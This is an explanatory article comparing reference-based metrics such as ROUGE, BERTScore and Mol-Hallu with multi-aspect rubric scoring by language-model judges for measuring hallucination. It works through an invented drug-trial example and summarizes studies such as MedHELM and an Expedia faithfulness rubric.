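# Scoring hallucination with multi-aspect rubrics, compared with reference-based metrics

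## Hallucination and the ways to measure it

In language model research, a hallucination is generated content that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. For example, a summary of a medical trial might give the wrong dose, or a legal brief might cite a case that doesn't exist. The surrounding text is usually fluent, so readers get little warning from the style. The three main ways to measure hallucination are comparing the text with a reference text that a person wrote in advance, scoring it against a rubric, and checking its claims one at a time.

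### Contradicting a source and adding to it

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage the document did not support, and later work extended it to any fluent falsehood. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) write in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that there is still no single operational definition. Under their own definition, a human expert decides what counts as a hallucination. The definition covers incoherent and unverified statements as well as false ones, if the text states them without qualification.

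Most papers divide hallucinations into two kinds. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and which may be true. For example, an article mentions trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the summary adds that China has begun some.

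In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark the hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were factually wrong. The systems they tested are long obsolete, and the share for a current model could be quite different. The paper's definition of hallucination has held up better. It excludes paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document, however different the wording.

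A text is faithful if it agrees with its given source, and factual if it agrees with what is true in the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a sentence stating Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which is factual but unfaithful. A summary that copies a misprint from its source is faithful but not factual. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test of hallucination relies on some reference world, a body of facts that determines which claims are true, and that the test's designers should state which one they are using.

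Some researchers want to keep factuality out of the definition of hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) redefine an extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games, that answer is factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction is useful to people who build models but hard for evaluators to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume that Wikipedia was in it. Under the older definition, extrinsic content is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so evaluators need only the source to identify it.

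### Source, reference text and world knowledge

The example in the table, including drug A, is invented. Systolic pressure is the upper number in a blood-pressure reading, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A first-line treatment is the one doctors try first. The example assumes that all 240 adults took the drug.

| Text | Wording | Held against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "In a trial of 240 adults, drug A lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg after 12 weeks." | |
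| Reference text | "Drug A reduced systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg in 240 adults." | Faithful |
| Output 1 | "Among 240 adults taking drug A, the upper blood-pressure reading fell by 8 mmHg." | Faithful paraphrase |
| Output 2 | "Drug A reduced systolic blood pressure by 18 mmHg in 240 adults." | Wrong number: intrinsic hallucination |
| Output 3 | "Drug A reduced systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg in 240 adults and is now first-line treatment." | Unsupported addition: extrinsic hallucination |

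The source is the document or data that the output is meant to be based on. The reference text is an example of a good answer or summary, usually written by a person. It is one of many possible good ones, and it leaves out some details from the source. An output that included "after 12 weeks" would be faithful to the source even though the reference text lacks those words.

World knowledge is everything outside the source that bears on whether a claim is true. For example, a clinical guideline could show whether drug A is a first-line treatment, which the source cannot. If the guideline recommended it as one, output 3 would be factual but still unfaithful to the source. In summarization, *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) counts a fact as a hallucination if the given context does not support it, even when the fact is correct.

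A reference text can itself contain information that the source doesn't support. In the BBC dataset that Maynez and colleagues used, the reference text is the introductory sentence that a journalist wrote for the article, and it often contains true facts that are missing from the rest of the article. One such sentence dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a year that doesn't appear in the rest of the article. A model that reproduced this sentence would match the reference text perfectly but would have hallucinated by the strict rule.

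Several papers call the source "the reference", which can be confusing. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, define a reference as a text containing the source or ground-truth information. Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, use "reference abstracts" for the scientific abstracts that a research assistant retrieved before answering. The term "reference-based" is even more confusing. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, apply it to a tool that checks claims against documents, and Ravichander and colleagues apply it to checks against Wikipedia or the web. In the older sense, a reference-based metric measures how similar an output is to a reference text.

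### Three approaches

A reference-based metric calculates how similar the output is to a reference text, without using the source. ROUGE does this by counting shared words, and BERTScore does it by comparing numerical representations of the words.

A rubric is a written set of criteria with a scale or points. Each aspect, such as numerical accuracy or unsupported additions, gets its own score, so outputs 2 and 3 could lose marks on different aspects. The scorer can be a person but is now usually a language model, called a judge, that scores another model's text. Generic rubrics apply to every question, while others list the facts that a good answer to a particular question must contain.

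Claim-level checking splits the output into individual claims and tests each against evidence, which may be the source, an encyclopaedia or search results. Output 3 would produce a claim about the 8 mmHg, one about the 240 adults and one about first-line treatment. The checker then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither.

### Testing the metric itself

All three approaches produce scores, and a score is worth something only if it moves with hallucination. Researchers test this in two ways.

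The older way to test a hallucination metric is to compare it with human labels. People mark the hallucinations in a set of outputs or rate the outputs' faithfulness, and the researcher measures how closely the metric follows their judgments. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a 2022 survey, describes this as the usual practice and reports that the same metric can perform very differently from one dataset to another. Human labels can also be unreliable. Li and colleagues had two experts sort scientific claims into supported, contradicted and unverifiable, and the two agreed on 55%. These were the harder claims, about half of the dataset, on which the first expert and a language model had already disagreed.

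The other way is to plant an error in one place in a good text and check whether the metric scores the original above the altered copy. Outputs 2 and 3 are altered copies of the reference text. Jing and colleagues had a language model plant errors in travel-industry summaries. It made an intrinsic error by changing a booking charge from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars, and an extrinsic one by adding that the charge was about the price of a new iPhone. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single medical errors, such as a wrong dose, in otherwise unchanged answers.

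Matched pairs have an advantage over human labels. The researcher knows where the error is, and the two texts barely differ in length or style, so little else can explain a difference in score. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. In *BUMP* (2022), people edited one error into each summary, and summarization models were less likely to produce the resulting text themselves. A good result on matched pairs therefore shows that a metric is sensitive to the kinds of errors people planted, but not how well it would detect a model's own mistakes.

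### The statistics

Suppose that a person and a judge each label the same 100 outputs, and that hallucinations are rare.

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: hallucinated | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Person: clean | 6 | 89 | 95 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 90 of the 100 outputs, but if the person's labels are correct, the judge has low precision and recall. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 1 of 7, or 14%. Its recall, the share of real hallucinations that it catches, is 1 of 5, or 20%.

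Cohen's kappa treats the two raters alike and asks how far their agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. Both would choose "hallucinated" with probability 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0035 and "clean" with probability 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.8835, so $p_e$ is 0.887. Kappa is then 0.013 / 0.113, or about 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation"; in this table it is 0.78. A judge that labeled every output clean would have a higher raw agreement, 95%, but a kappa of 0.

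Kappa is low here because hallucinations are rare. With the same ten disagreements but 45 outputs that both raters call hallucinated and 45 that both call clean, kappa would be 0.80. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect in data from two vets who examined dogs' eyes to decide whether the dogs were fit to breed. For left eyes, the vets agreed in 53 of 60 cases, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the passes and failures but kept the number of agreements at 53, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can even be higher when agreement is lower. The two experts who agreed on only 55% of the scientific claims had a kappa of 0.30, because all three of their labels were fairly common.

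Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some see it as a reason to drop kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) found a kappa of 0.04 despite 84% agreement. They recommended Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.88. AC1 seems a poor choice when hallucinations are rare. For the table above it is 0.89, although the judge missed four out of five hallucinations, and the judge that passes everything would get 0.95.

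*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes a better objection, that correcting for chance is irrelevant where the truth is known, because what matters then is whether the judge is right. Its preferred measure is the average of the share of hallucinated outputs that the judge catches and the share of clean outputs that it passes. The judge here scores 0.57, while one that passes everything would score 0.50. Published work still commonly reports kappa, which can be interpreted well enough when recall and the hallucination rate are reported with it. Comparing kappas between datasets with different hallucination rates is much riskier.

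Scores on a scale need other statistics. Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only their order. If people rate five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.90, the order is identical and the rank correlation is 1, but the Pearson correlation is 0.75 because the last score is much higher than the rest.

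Neither correlation shows whether a judge is consistently too harsh. If people give three outputs 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, both correlations are 1. The intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between outputs with the total variation, can show the difference. A constant gap between raters lowers its absolute-agreement form, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) uses for scores of legal summaries. For these three outputs, that form gives 0.33. The consistency form excludes the gap and would give 1, so an intraclass correlation means little unless its form is known.

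For matched pairs, Farrow and colleagues use the paired AUROC, which is how often the metric scores the correct text above its altered twin, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{1}[S_i^{+} > S_i^{-}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[S_i^{+} = S_i^{-}]\right)$$

Here $S_i^{+}$ is the score of the correct text in pair $i$, $S_i^{-}$ is the score of its twin, $N$ is the number of pairs, and each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A metric that ranks six of ten pairs correctly, ties two and reverses two scores 0.7. A metric that ranks four correctly and ties the other six also scores 0.7, although it never scores the wrong text higher, so it helps to know the number of ties alongside the AUROC.

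## The case for comparing with a reference text

The best-known reference-based metrics are BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. Researchers designed them for translation, summarization and image captions, not for hallucination. The argument for using them to score hallucination is that an output is more likely to be wrong if it departs from a correct text.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference text. If the output repeats an n-gram, it counts only as many times as it occurs in the reference text. The score is

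$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

The weights $w_n$ are normally 1/4 each, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four precisions. The brevity penalty $BP$ is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference text, and otherwise $e^{1-r/c}$, where $r$ and $c$ are the lengths in words of the reference text and the output. In the invented example about drug A, the reference text is "Drug A reduced systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg in 240 adults." An output that stopped after "blood pressure" would have perfect precision at every $n$, but it would have only 6 words to the reference text's 12, so its BLEU score would be $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

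*ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar measures for summaries, with more emphasis on recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words:

$$R = \frac{m}{|x|}, \qquad P = \frac{m}{|\hat{x}|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $m$ is the number of shared words, $|x|$ is the number of words in the reference text, and $|\hat{x}|$ is the number in the output. F1 combines recall and precision into one score. ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but $m$ is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

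The table shows the results of applying these formulas to the three outputs about drug A. Capital letters and punctuation don't affect the results, and a hyphenated word counts as two words.

| Output | Words | Shared words | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Faithful paraphrase | 15 | 9 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 2. Wrong number | 12 | 11 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
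| 3. Unsupported addition | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The paraphrase is "Among 240 adults taking drug A, the upper blood-pressure reading fell by 8 mmHg." It shares nine words with the reference text ("240", "adults", "drug", "A", "blood", "pressure", "by", "8" and "mmHg"), which gives a precision of 9/15, a recall of 9/12 and an F1 of 0.67. The longest common subsequence has seven words because "240 adults" comes first in the paraphrase but last in the reference text. BLEU is 0 because the two texts have no run of four words in common. A zero is less likely in normal use because researchers add up the n-gram counts over a whole test set before calculating BLEU.

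Output 2 differs from the reference text in one word, with "18" instead of "8", and gets the highest score on all three metrics. BLEU drops the most because every n-gram containing the wrong number fails to match, leaving only five of the nine four-word sequences as matches. Output 3 contains the entire reference text, so its recall is 1. Its six extra words about first-line treatment reduce only its precision.

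### Comparing embeddings

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact word matches with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The embeddings come from a language model such as BERT and depend on the rest of the sentence, so "fell" in the paraphrase can match "reduced" in the reference text. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the embeddings all have length 1, it is simply their product. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between word $i$ of the reference text and word $j$ of the output, and $r$ and $c$ again for the lengths of the two texts, the formulas are

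$$P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For precision, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the reference text for each word of the output, and averages those similarities. For recall, it does the same in the other direction. The matching is greedy, so two words can have the same best match. The next table shows how this works for three words of output 2. It uses assumed similarities, not ones calculated with a real model, and treats each word as one unit, although BERT splits some words into pieces.

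| Output 2 | "by" in reference | "8" in reference | "mmHg" in reference | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "by" | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| "18" | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| "mmHg" | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The wrong number matches the right one at 0.90 because both are small numbers in the same position. If the other 11 words match at 0.98, precision is (11 × 0.98 + 0.90) / 12, or 0.97, and recall and F are the same. For the paraphrase, suppose the nine shared words match at 0.93, since their contexts differ more, and all the others at 0.80. F is then 0.89. On these assumptions, the gap between the version with the wrong number and the paraphrase shrinks from 0.25 with ROUGE-1 to 0.08, but the version with the wrong number still scores higher.

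The averaging matters as much as the similarity of the two numbers. In a 200-word answer, even if one word's best-match similarity fell from 1 to 0, precision would drop by only 0.005, apart from small effects on its neighbours' embeddings. Because raw scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, the software can rescale a precision score $P$ to $(P-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score for unrelated sentences. This spreads the scores out without changing their order.

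Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it correlated better with human judgments than earlier metrics did. This is good evidence that BERTScore measures general quality in those tasks, but not that it detects hallucination, since a translation can be poor without containing any.

### Cost, repeatability and short answers

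Reference-based metrics are very cheap. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine language models on medical tasks and used three of them as a jury to score the free-text outputs. At May 2025 prices, the jury's maximum cost ranged from $766 to $960 for each model evaluated. Generating GPT-4o mini's answers to all 35 benchmarks cost at most $39, about a twentieth of the cost of judging its free-text answers. Computing ROUGE on the same outputs costs almost nothing on an ordinary computer. This difference matters a lot to a team that wants to score every version of a model during training.

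Reference-based metrics are also repeatable. The same two texts always give the same ROUGE score, and anyone can check it by hand. BERTScore depends on a language model, but one with fixed weights that anyone can download. According to *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the software's page on the Python package repository PyPI, each score comes with a code that identifies the embedding model, the layer and the software versions. Scores from commercial judges are harder to reproduce, since a company can update or withdraw the model. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that a judge's agreement with experts may vary by task, model, prompt or criterion, so a check on one version of a judge may not hold for the next. A downloadable judge with fixed settings would remove much of this problem, but it would cost more to run.

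Repeatability should make scores comparable across papers that use the same reference texts and settings. Small differences in settings can change a score a lot. If the software kept "blood-pressure" as one word, the paraphrase about drug A would share only 7 of its 14 words with the reference text, and its ROUGE-1 score would fall from 0.67 to 0.54.

These metrics work best for short answers with one right wording. If the question is how much drug A lowered blood pressure and the reference text is "8 mmHg", the answer "18 mmHg" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.5 instead of 0.92, because the error is now half of the text. An exact-match rule would give it 0. Bedi and colleagues use exact match for multiple-choice questions and an overlap score for lists of billing codes. Using a judge for these tasks would increase the cost and add little.

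Many evaluations of longer answers combine the approaches. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports word matching alongside scores from a judge that also receives the reference answer. A reference text can also bring a judge's scores closer to experts' scores. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, experts scored the reasoning of twelve models, and the models' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A judge given an expert's reasoning for comparison produced averages of 0.48 to 0.77, while the judge without it produced averages of 0.82 to 0.91. This supports keeping reference texts but not necessarily the similarity formulas, since BERTScore gave the top rank to the model that the experts ranked last.

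### MedHELM's comparison with clinicians

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the later version of MedHELM published in *Nature Medicine*, directly compares ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the jury. Twenty clinicians rated 56 outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two clinicians rating each output. Of these, 31 were clinical notes based on doctor-patient conversations, from the ACI-Bench dataset, and 25 were answers to patients' questions, from MEDIQA. The jury, made up of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same three qualities, and its score was the average of all nine ratings.

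The table gives the intraclass correlations with the clinicians' ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the average agreement between pairs of clinicians.

| Outputs | Jury | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Pairs of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.474 (0.100–0.690) | 0.441 (0.050–0.670) | 0.361 (0–0.630) | 0.426 (0.295–0.585) |
| Clinical notes | 0.305 (0–0.670) | 0.250 (0–0.640) | 0.445 (0–0.730) | 0.458 (0.201–0.945) |
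| Patients' questions | 0.625 (0.150–0.830) | 0.668 (0.250–0.850) | 0.343 (0–0.710) | 0.520 (0.500–0.534) |

The jury's lead over BERTScore is 0.033, much smaller than the width of the intervals. ROUGE-L beat the jury on clinical notes and BERTScore beat it on patients' questions, but neither beat it on both. When Bedi and colleagues compared the methods output by output, the jury did substantially better in 32–34% of cases and the formulas did better in 27–29%.

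All of these correlations are weak. Bedi and colleagues first put each rater's scores on a common scale, so a consistently harsh rater would not lower the correlation. They also used the intraclass correlation for the average of two sets of scores, which gives higher values than the one for a single rater. If the two sets are equally spread, 0.474 and 0.441 correspond to Pearson correlations of only about 0.31 and 0.28.

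Bedi and colleagues treat ROUGE and BERTScore as secondary metrics because of their "limited alignment with clinical judgment", but their results give little reason to prefer the jury to BERTScore on these grounds. However, the clinicians' combined ratings do not measure hallucination. A clear and complete note with one wrong dose could get a fairly high rating from a clinician and a high BERTScore. Even if the jury were much better than BERTScore at detecting the wrong dose, this comparison would barely show it.

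### Mol-Hallu

In scientific text, the errors that matter are often in a few technical terms, so it makes sense to give those terms more weight. BERTScore has an option to give rare words more weight, but according to its release notes on PyPI, the option is off by default because the improvement was inconsistent. *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) goes further with Mol-Hallu, a metric for descriptions of molecules. The model being scored receives a molecule's structure as a string of characters and a question about it, and answers in ordinary sentences.

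Mol-Hallu needs a list of scientific entities, such as chemical groups, properties, uses and natural sources. Li and colleagues used a Llama model to label the entities in two chemical datasets. After filtering and human review, they had 97,219 entities, about half of them structural terms.

The metric calculates precision separately for entities and for other words, using n-grams of one to four words as BLEU does. An entity in the output gets full credit if it appears in the reference answer. Otherwise it can get credit from a longer description of the molecule:

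$$w(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[e_j \in \bar{T}]$$

Here $e$ is a phrase with $n$ entities, and $\bar{T}$ is the set of entities in the description. A phrase with two entities, one of which is in the description, gets half credit. A correct fact from the description no longer counts as an error, which partly solves the problem that a reference answer is one of many possible good answers.

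The next step combines the precision for entities, $P_{\text{entity}}$, with the precision for other words, $P_{\text{other}}$:

$$P = \gamma P_{\text{other}} + (1-\gamma)P_{\text{entity}}, \qquad \gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{total}}}}$$

$N_{\text{wrong}}$ is the number of wrong entities in the output, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of entities in it. If none are wrong, $\gamma$ is 1 and only the other words affect precision. If one in four is wrong, $\gamma$ already falls to 0.5. If all are wrong, $\gamma$ is 0 and matching ordinary words cannot raise precision. Mol-Hallu then calculates recall against the reference answer and combines it with precision into an F1 score.

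In one of the paper's examples, the reference answer is "This organic compound belongs to the class of benzamides." The output has the same first eight words but ends with "carboxylic acid". Mol-Hallu gives this completely wrong answer 1.6%, while the standard metrics all score it above 80%. The paper's table lists 83.8% for BLEU, 82.6% for ROUGE and 85.7% for METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms. The paper's text lists 83.8%, 87.5% and 91.5% instead, but the two higher figures match the table's entry for a different answer, so they are probably a copying mistake.

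The other six examples are less impressive, with Mol-Hallu scores of 43% to 68%. In one, the reference answer describes a compound that may react with nucleophiles and bases because of its ketone and lactone groups. The output replaces all four terms and attributes the reactivity to "solubility and reactivity groups", which is meaningless. Mol-Hallu gives it 66.1%, well below the 92–94% from the standard metrics but above the 62.2% average for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 20 models that Li and colleagues tested. A Mol-Hallu score is therefore hard to interpret as an amount of hallucination.

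Mol-Hallu may work better than ROUGE for comparing models. Three sizes of a chemistry model, MolT5, have almost the same ROUGE-1 scores, between 55.0 and 55.7. Their Mol-Hallu scores are 59.0 for the small version, 44.7 for the middle one and 60.1 for the large one. If the middle version hallucinates more, as its lower Mol-Hallu score suggests, ROUGE-1 does not detect the difference, but Li and colleagues do not report expert ratings that would confirm this.

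### CHARM and RCHARM

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Large Molecular Language Model via Relation-aware Multimodal Collaboration*, leave out ordinary words altogether. A program named BERN2 finds the biomedical entities in a description of a molecule, and Park and colleagues keep those it identifies with a confidence of at least 0.9. They then calculate two error rates:

$$\text{CHARM} = \frac{\text{hallucinated entities}}{\text{all entities in the output}}, \qquad \text{RCHARM} = \frac{\text{reference entities missing from the output}}{\text{all reference entities}}$$

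Suppose a reference description contains four entities and an output contains five, three of which are in the reference. If the other two are hallucinated, CHARM is 2/5, or 40%. The output omits one reference entity, so RCHARM is 1/4, or 25%. Lower is better for both. RCHARM measures omissions, which are not hallucinations, but without it a model could get a low CHARM by mentioning only one safe entity.

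Park and colleagues' own model, CoLLaMo, had a CHARM of 58.5% and an RCHARM of 59.9%. GPT-4o had 99.0% and 98.4%, which fell to 74.0% and 75.1% when its prompt included a few example descriptions. GPT-4o probably learned more from the examples about the usual content and wording of such descriptions than about the molecule in question. Its BLEU score also rose from 1.6 to 31.1, while a judge's rating of its descriptions hardly changed, from 1.99 to 2.15 out of 5. CHARM may therefore still depend quite heavily on similarity to the reference text. Park and colleagues do not compare it with human ratings either.

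### What the repairs still need

Both repairs depend on finding the right terms. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their list covers small molecules well but proteins and other fields poorly, so a new field needs a new list. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* applies the idea to medicine, where the details that matter include how long a patient has had symptoms. Numbers are a particular problem. BERN2 identifies names such as those of genes, diseases and chemicals, so replacing 8 mmHg with 18 mmHg would not change the CHARM score. Mol-Hallu would treat the wrong number as an ordinary word unless it was on the list.

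Reference-based metrics also need a reference text that is correct and reasonably complete. In a MedHELM dataset for summarizing radiology reports, some reference texts contain information from the patient's record that the models never received. A faithful summary loses recall for omitting this information, while a summary that happens to guess it gains recall. Giving medical terms more weight would make this worse, because the missing information is likely to contain them. Mol-Hallu's longer description helps when the reference answer is too short, but a newly discovered molecule is unlikely to have such a description.

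## The case for scoring several aspects with a rubric

The main weakness of reference-based metrics is that a good answer can look quite unlike the reference text. With a rubric, the judge compares the output with written criteria, which the output can meet in any wording. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write that different evaluators should be able to apply a rubric's criteria independently and get the same results.

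### Building a rubric

The first step in writing a rubric is to choose the aspects. For hallucination, they could be numerical accuracy, other contradictions of the source and unsupported additions. Many rubrics cover much more. The medical benchmark HealthBench divides its criteria among accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Only accuracy is directly about hallucination, so a model can raise its overall score just by writing more clearly.

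The judge can rate each aspect on a scale, such as 1 to 5, or answer yes-or-no questions about it. It can also give one overall score for all the aspects together.

A scale needs a description of each score, because otherwise the judge has to decide what a 3 means. Examples can also help, but not always. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B grade the word choice in student essays. When they added context and three graded essays to the rubric, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.452 to 0.554, but Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

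The judge also has to see the source to score faithfulness. Without a source, it relies on its own knowledge or on facts stated in the criteria. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, requires every criterion to contain all the information the judge needs. Under this rule, a criterion could be "says that drug A lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg" but not "gives the correct fall in blood pressure."

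Many rubrics require the judge to explain its score. People can then check the explanation, and writing it may also make the score more accurate.

Finally, the rubric's author needs a rule for combining the scores. A simple average can hide a serious error. For example, an output that gets 5 for clarity, completeness and style but 1 for accuracy averages 4 out of 5. The author can give accuracy more weight, or learn from human ratings how to combine the aspects, as the LLM-Rubric method does. Huynh and colleagues used a stricter rule to compare essays, counting one as better only if it scored at least as high on every aspect and higher on at least one.

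### A five-point rubric for travel summaries

Jing and colleagues at the travel company Expedia wrote a faithfulness rubric with four aspects. Factual consistency means that every fact in the output, including numbers and names, comes from the source. Adjective regularity means that the adjectives match those in the source or are synonyms of them. Knowledge congruence means that the output adds no outside information, and style alignment means that it keeps the source's language and tone. This last aspect makes the rubric measure slightly more than faithfulness, because a change of tone is not a hallucination.

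The judge received the source, the output and instructions on all four aspects. It returned an explanation and a single score, so only the explanation could show which aspect was at fault. The table summarizes the score descriptions.

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | The source supports all the information |
| 4 | The source does not support one minor item, but this would not harm the reader's experience |
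| 3 | The source does not support several items, but none would harm the reader's experience |
| 2 | One or more items are false and unsupported, and at least some would harm the reader's experience |
| 1 | Most or all of the information is false or unsupported and would harm the reader's experience |

Jing and colleagues took text from four of the company's production systems. The first dataset had GPT-4o's summaries of whole customer-support conversations, and the second had its summaries of particular topics in chats with a virtual agent. The third had summaries of review snippets, each under 100 characters. The fourth had headlines and descriptions of holiday properties, which Claude 3 Haiku wrote from structured data such as lists of amenities.

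They treated all of this text as faithful and had GPT-4o write two altered versions of each sentence, one with a changed fact and one with an added fact.

To test whether the scores changed with the amount of hallucination, Jing and colleagues took 51 five-sentence conversation summaries and replaced from zero to five sentences in each with altered versions. The table shows the average scores for the unaltered summaries and for those with all five sentences replaced.

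| Judge | Explanation required | Unaltered | Five contradictions | Five additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 4.90 | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4 | No | 4.84 | 1.57 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 4.92 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 4.62 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 4.35 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 4.78 | 1.39 | 2.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 2.62 | 1.07 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 3.06 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
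| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No | 4.61 | 3.67 | 3.82 |

GPT-4's scores closely tracked the number of planted errors. When one sentence in five was altered, its average score was 3.23 for contradictions and 4.13 for additions. When two were altered, the averages were 2.26 and 3.15. The rubric probably explains much of the difference between contradictions and additions, since it assigns a 4 to a summary with one minor, harmless addition. Jing and colleagues say that they made the rubric lenient towards additions and that a stricter version could detect more of them. Being able to make this kind of change by editing a sentence is an advantage over ROUGE.

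The same rubric was almost useless with Claude 3 Haiku, whose average score fell only from 5.00 to 4.65 when every sentence contradicted the source. In one case, nobody had changed a reservation according to the source, but the altered sentence claimed several changes. Haiku still scored the sentence 5, and its output described the sentence as consistent with the source. Llama 3.1 8B scored too harshly, with an average of 2.62 even for the unaltered summaries.

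Removing the explanation made GPT-4 more lenient, especially towards additions, and changed Llama 3.1 70B less. But for the two weakest judges, the gap between the scores of unaltered and altered summaries grew. Haiku's gap for contradictions rose from 0.35 to 0.94. Jing and colleagues dismiss this as unresponsiveness in a judge that is no longer thinking, which is hard to accept because the scores responded more to the errors. An explanation seems to help a judge that can already find the errors, but it slowed GPT-4 from 1.5 to 6.8 seconds per text.

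The paper's appendix includes a baseline that combines ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore. Faithful texts should have scored 5 and altered sentences 1, and the baseline was wrong by 1.77 points on average, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 1.79 for Haiku. The baseline was worse than Haiku at separating faithful from altered sentences, even though their average errors were similar. Judging from their errors, the baseline gave average scores of 2.36 to faithful sentences, 2.25 to contradictions and 2.30 to additions, while Haiku gave 4.63, 3.24 and 4.14.

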